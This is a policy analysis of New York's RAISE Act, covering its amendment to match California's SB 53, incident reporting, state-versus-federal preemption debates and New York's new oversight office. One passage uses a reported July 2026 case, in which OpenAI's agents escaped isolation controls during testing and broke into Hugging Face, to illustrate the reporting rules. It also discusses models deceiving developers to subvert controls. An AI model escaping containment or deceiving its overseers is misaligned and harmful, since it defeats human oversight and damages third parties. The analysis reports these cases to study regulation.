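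The sample report is slightly too short, though another clause would fix it. A report had to explain why the incident qualified, and an incident qualified by increasing the risk of *critical harm*, so worry about further break-ins would not have been enough. Deciding what to report would have been harder. People misuse popular models constantly, and a lab's lawyers would have had to judge which cases were evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz did not discuss that work, but it hardly supports a longer deadline, since the time limit began only once the company had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

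The rewrite kept the 72-hour deadline and the request for "a short and plain statement" but changed the list of incidents. Before the vote on the amendment, the San Francisco Public Press argued that the new definition, copied from California, turned an early-warning system into "post-disaster documentation". Its main example was the theft of model weights. The June text would have required a lab to report a theft within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the lab need not report the theft until it leads to a death or bodily injury, which may be months later.

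Senator Gounardes's spokesman said the sponsors wrote the original provision "to close a loophole" in California's law. Gounardes said of the governor's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," and hoped to return to the issue.

The criticism is right about stolen weights and mostly right about loss of control, where a report also requires a death or injury. But it does not describe the whole law, since the provision on deceptive models and the summaries of internal risks do not depend on anyone being hurt. The new office might use its rulemaking power to restore prompt reporting of stolen weights, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately tied those reports to injury.

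The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of the two definitions, though neither version was in force at the time. The discussion below is an illustration, not a legal finding, and assumes that the agents ran on a frontier model.

Under the June text, the case for a report is strong, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to file it. The agents attacked another company during OpenAI's testing and got past the controls meant to isolate them, which fits both autonomous behavior and a critical failure of controls. Breaking into a company's computers without human direction is also close to the criminal conduct in the definition of critical harm, so it would be hard to deny that the risk of such harm had increased.

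Under the amended law, most of the grounds for requiring a report would not apply, because there was no known death or injury and nothing suggests damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining ground is deception. OpenAI would have had to report if the agents used "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Each condition is open to dispute. Escaping from an isolated system is not necessarily deception, and a company might say that a test of its agents was meant to reveal this conduct. A cautious company would probably report anyway, but one that preferred not to would have a respectable argument for staying silent, which it would not have had under the June text.

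Even a prompt report may have little effect. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) noted in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that neither state's law has a framework for analyzing the reports officials receive. The public will not see the reports, because the amended law exempts them from New York's freedom-of-information rules and provides only for anonymized totals in a yearly report.

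### The governor's reasons and the verdicts on the rewrite

Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) described an apparent stalemate, in which she treated this as her best offer and legislators could not accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* described a veto as possible.

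The legislators did get some of what they wanted. Lapowsky had reported that the governor's proposal capped fines at $1 million, but the final text allows $3 million for repeat violations. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that efforts to extend the reporting deadline to as much as California's fifteen days failed.

Hochul gave a brief public explanation for moving towards SB 53, although Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that she gave none. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

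The complaint about specificity explains part of the rewrite. The amended law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, while the plan in the June text had fewer and vaguer requirements. The complaint could also justify removing the deployment ban, whose wording Frazier and the Reason Foundation had attacked. It does not explain why fines fell by 90 percent, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million. It also does not explain the change to the provision on weight theft, which was about as concrete as anything in the bill.

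Phillips-Robins and Singer suspected that Hochul chose SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Consistent with this, Gounardes said the negotiators "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked, so she does not seem to have simply adopted the local industry's draft.

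*The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, called the loss of the deployment ban perhaps the most significant change. It found the New York and California laws largely identical in scope and core requirements. The remaining differences included New York's shorter reporting deadline, rulemaking power and ownership disclosure statements, and California's whistleblower protections.

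The comparison is useful on the final law but less reliable on the June text. It describes the $100 million threshold as annual spending, when it was a running total. It also reverses part of the causation test, so that harm would count only if the developer could *not* reasonably have prevented it. It calls the new framework more prescriptive than the old safety plan, which is true of the subjects covered. But the June text required protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked, while the amended law requires a developer to describe how it handles the risk and then follow that description.

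Analysts disagreed about whether the Act's resemblance to California's law was good. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reported that some safety advocates thought the amendments had considerably watered down the Act. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the convergence mattered more than the differences, because developers did not face a second, conflicting set of rules. *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the convergence a "Sacramento Effect", meaning that California's law had set the pattern for another state.

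One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said there was little difference between signing the governor's version and vetoing the bill, since the same companies already had to obey the same rules in California. That was fair to the opening proposal, which would have given New York little beyond a second attorney general able to enforce those rules, but it is too harsh on the final law. If a model injures someone after escaping its developer's control, the developer must report it to New York within three days, compared with fifteen for California, and New York's office can demand further information without a new statute.

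## Whether a state can regulate frontier AI: the debate in 2026

From January, New York's new office will supervise companies based mostly in California that sell the same models everywhere. Before the RAISE Act existed, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that supervising such companies was a job for Congress. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, summarize Ball and Rozenshtein's proposal as having Congress set a uniform national standard for AI and declare that it overrides contradictory state and local rules.

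The 2024 article is about who should regulate AI. It predates the clauses New York's sponsors wrote, so it cannot show what Ball thought of them. It also gives little support to Salib's charge that both writers habitually oppose such laws, because someone who wants a national standard may still favor regulation.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Frazier wrote the May 2025 article with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a month before the legislature voted on RAISE. The bill was their opening example. They raised the objections about mismatched auditors, vague wording and the burden on smaller companies that Frazier repeated in June. They also argued that a patchwork of state rules would make the United States lose ground to China.

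They offered Congress two tools, express preemption, which would replace state rules with a federal standard, and a "learning period moratorium", which would only pause new rules while Congress studied the subject. Their precedents were the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred states from prohibiting anyone from offering telephone service, and a 1998 law against discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce.

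The telephone precedent is weaker than it looks because a federal regulator had supervised that industry for six decades when Congress cut back the states' role, and frontier AI had nothing comparable in 2025. Frazier and Thierer accepted that Congress might later add light rules, including "minimum transparency standards for some AI frontier systems", but called such details secondary to taking the power away from the states. They disagreed with Salib mainly about which should come first, since Salib wanted to keep a state law until a federal one existed. The amended RAISE Act consists largely of transparency standards for frontier systems, so Frazier and Thierer's remaining objection would be that a state enacted them.

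The thousand bills in their title were also a poor guide to what frontier developers would face. By July 2026 states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, or about one in eight, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Only three states had a frontier law like New York's. A company selling hiring software or chatbots for children may still have good reason to complain of a patchwork of state laws.

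### Three laws that mostly match

The fear of conflicting frontier AI laws was reasonable in the summer of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the state bills that July and found that New York's would have barred some releases, while California's revised SB 53 concentrated on transparency and whistleblowers. Hochul's rewrite then removed most of these differences, so a developer that had prepared for California's law had already done most of what New York required. In February 2026 Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that, for frontier AI at least, the "worst fears" of those who wanted preemption had not come true.

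Illinois strengthened the case for state regulation when Governor JB Pritzker signed its frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely mirroring those of California and New York, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three. OpenAI endorsed the shared model as the basis of a national standard in practice, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

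But Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, which neither California nor New York does. Whether this counts as a patchwork depends on whether the laws conflict or only add requirements. On incident reporting and audits, a developer can obey all three states by following the strictest rule. Reporting an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's fifteen-day deadline, and hiring an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere.

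Complying with many states' laws still costs money. Economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), comparing it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats had to stop repeatedly to pay tolls. The comparison fits the charges that fund New York's oversight office much better than it fits safety frameworks, because a company can publish one framework for every state, but if many states copied the charges, each would collect its own. Three such charges would probably be minor for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

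The two laws may not stay aligned either. On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency power to shut down AI systems, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, described the plan as one other states might follow. According to Spangler, Hochul had said in September that New York could look into its own "kill switch". If the two states design shutdown powers separately, they could create conflicts that disclosure rules have not. For instance, one state could order a company to suspend a model that customers in the other rely on.

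John Bailey's October 2026 study at AEI supports the approach that the three states share. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. AEI's Rinehart had been judging a stricter draft, but he also thought the model was the wrong thing to regulate, and the two seem to disagree on that point.

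### The commerce clause and the White House

A court could strike down a state AI law even if Congress never passed an AI law of its own. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and judges have long inferred from this that the states' power over that trade is limited. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause, because it applies where Congress has not used its power.

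RAISE treats New York companies no better than others, so a challenge would have to rest on its burden or its reach. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks RAISE would be safer than California's SB 53 because it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. If a Texas company trained a frontier model and offered it only to Texans, RAISE would not apply, but to escape SB 53 the company would have to argue that California could not constitutionally regulate it.

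But that company is hypothetical. The leading labs all have customers in New York, so the two laws cover much the same firms in practice. The Supreme Court also made this kind of challenge harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. It upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states, and rejected the theory that a law is invalid merely because it controls business elsewhere. The decision weakens Frazier and Thierer's claim that SB 1047 would have been "constitutionally problematic" because of its effects outside California. It also lends some support to the Future of Privacy Forum's reasoning, since the pork law, like RAISE, depended on activity inside the state. Both frontier laws would probably survive, and the territorial limit would matter more if New York later added heavier duties.

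President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the authority to override state law. They expected that only Congress could displace RAISE, and so far they have been right.

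They were less accurate about the administration's intentions. A leaked draft of the order had called SB 53 burdensome, and because the published version did not, they inferred that California's and New York's laws were no longer main targets. But Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, lists RAISE among the "woke" state laws the administration cited to defend that plan. In September, although New York had copied California, a White House official answered Hochul by telling Spangler's newspaper, Newsday, that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

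### What Congress might put in its place

The most detailed federal proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call covered their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that Congress would do more harm than good by passing it unchanged. His article is the most careful treatment of what a state can and cannot do.

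Bullock praises the federal draft because of the federal government's capacity to regulate. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its precautions, and the state had no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and no Illinois agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for published frameworks. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year, would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest.

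New York's office can write rules, and Bullock accepts that it could in theory use them to demand better frameworks. But he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. He also admits that the department might not try, given Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's skepticism about AI safety. If it has little interest in the work, it could easily achieve less than New York's office despite having more resources.

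In exchange for a federal audit and reporting system, the draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators read this as covering only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would accept replacing those three state systems with a federal one, but he did not expect courts to read the ban so narrowly. In cases under other statutes, judges had looked at what a state law does in practice and had refused to let states avoid preemption through careful wording.

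For example, a law on chatbots for children might address only the company that operates the chatbot. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development and strike it down. Bullock thought parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, would almost certainly be struck down. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. The ban on state regulation of AI development would have covered the years when he expected AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states had found it far easier than Congress to pass laws.

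He acknowledges that his prediction about the courts is uncertain, because no earlier preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating" and several of the cases involved broader wording. That uncertainty is a good reason to redraft the clause, which Congress could do by listing the subjects it meant to take over from the states.

Obernolte and Trahan moved some way in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. Those subjects are narrower than "development" and close to the trade Bullock wanted, though the effect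 on other state laws would depend on the wording of the preemption clause. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. It could therefore cover a well-funded lab with no sales, which New York's revenue test excuses from most duties.

Congress has little time left to pass it. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after RAISE takes effect.

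Democrats won the November elections, so the next Congress will start from a different position. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that new members want heavier regulation but will need a bill that survives a presidential veto. Preemption will be part of any bargain. Londono (2026) had already insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October article on a Senate proposal, that a federal framework must override state law to be worth having. On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced a rival bipartisan plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

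### New York's office and its workload

Frazier's and later Bullock's doubts about state capacity can now be compared with what New York has built. Its oversight office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). In September 2026 the office made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. A week later the attorney general named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her economic justice division, to lead the new enforcement unit, which was still hiring.

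These late starts are less alarming given the likely workload. If ten large frontier developers register, the office will receive about forty summaries of internal risk assessments a year, which a small staff can read, plus incident reports. The parent department also has relevant experience. Since 2017 it has enforced a cybersecurity rule requiring banks and insurers to report serious breaches within 72 hours.

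Judging the quality of the documents is harder. A compliance lawyer can see that a framework omits a required subject or that a report arrived late, but deciding whether a lab has underestimated the chance that its model will evade control takes people who have tested such models, and the labs pay those people far more than a state can. New York's office could make rules on what a summary must contain. Those rules would supply part of the framework for analysis that Phillips-Robins and Singer found missing, and would at least let the office's staff compare companies.

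The attorney general can also get information from technology workers who know of dangerous or illegal AI development, through a portal her office publicized shortly before Gilman's appointment. The portal partly makes up for the whistleblower section the sponsors deleted, but it does not protect workers from being fired. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggested that New York's general whistleblower law may already provide that protection.

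### The predictions of 2025

Frazier and Salib predicted what would happen if New York passed its bill, and events over the past eighteen months have tested some of their predictions.

| Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frazier: several auditors would judge each lab by different criteria | Only Illinois requires audits |
| Frazier: courts in different states would read similar laws differently | Untested in New York, whose law is not yet in force |
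| Salib: other states might copy New York | Illinois did, but New York had first copied California |
| Salib: Congress would not soon pass a safety law of its own | It has not |
| Salib: Congress could still override the states later | It still can, and bills to do so are pending |

Salib's predictions have proved more accurate than Frazier's, though the comparison is a little unfair because Frazier was writing about a stricter bill. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the June text could lead to meaningfully different rules in New York and California. New York avoided that because Hochul insisted on changing the text. The forecast about auditors may also have been early, since Newsom's plan includes mandatory outside oversight and Gounardes has a verification bill in Albany. If both became law with their own standards, labs would face roughly what Frazier and Thierer described.

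Salib was too pessimistic about the quality of federal bills. He expected a random AI bill from Congress to be worse than New York's, but Bullock found the rules in the Obernolte–Trahan draft stronger than those of any state. The draft's transparency section also took some provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. The earlier state laws did not stop Congress from writing a better one, and they probably made the drafting easier.

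Although Congress had not acted, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. No state law, including New York's, could have prevented the order. Bullock treats the episode as the best argument for a federal statute, because officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.
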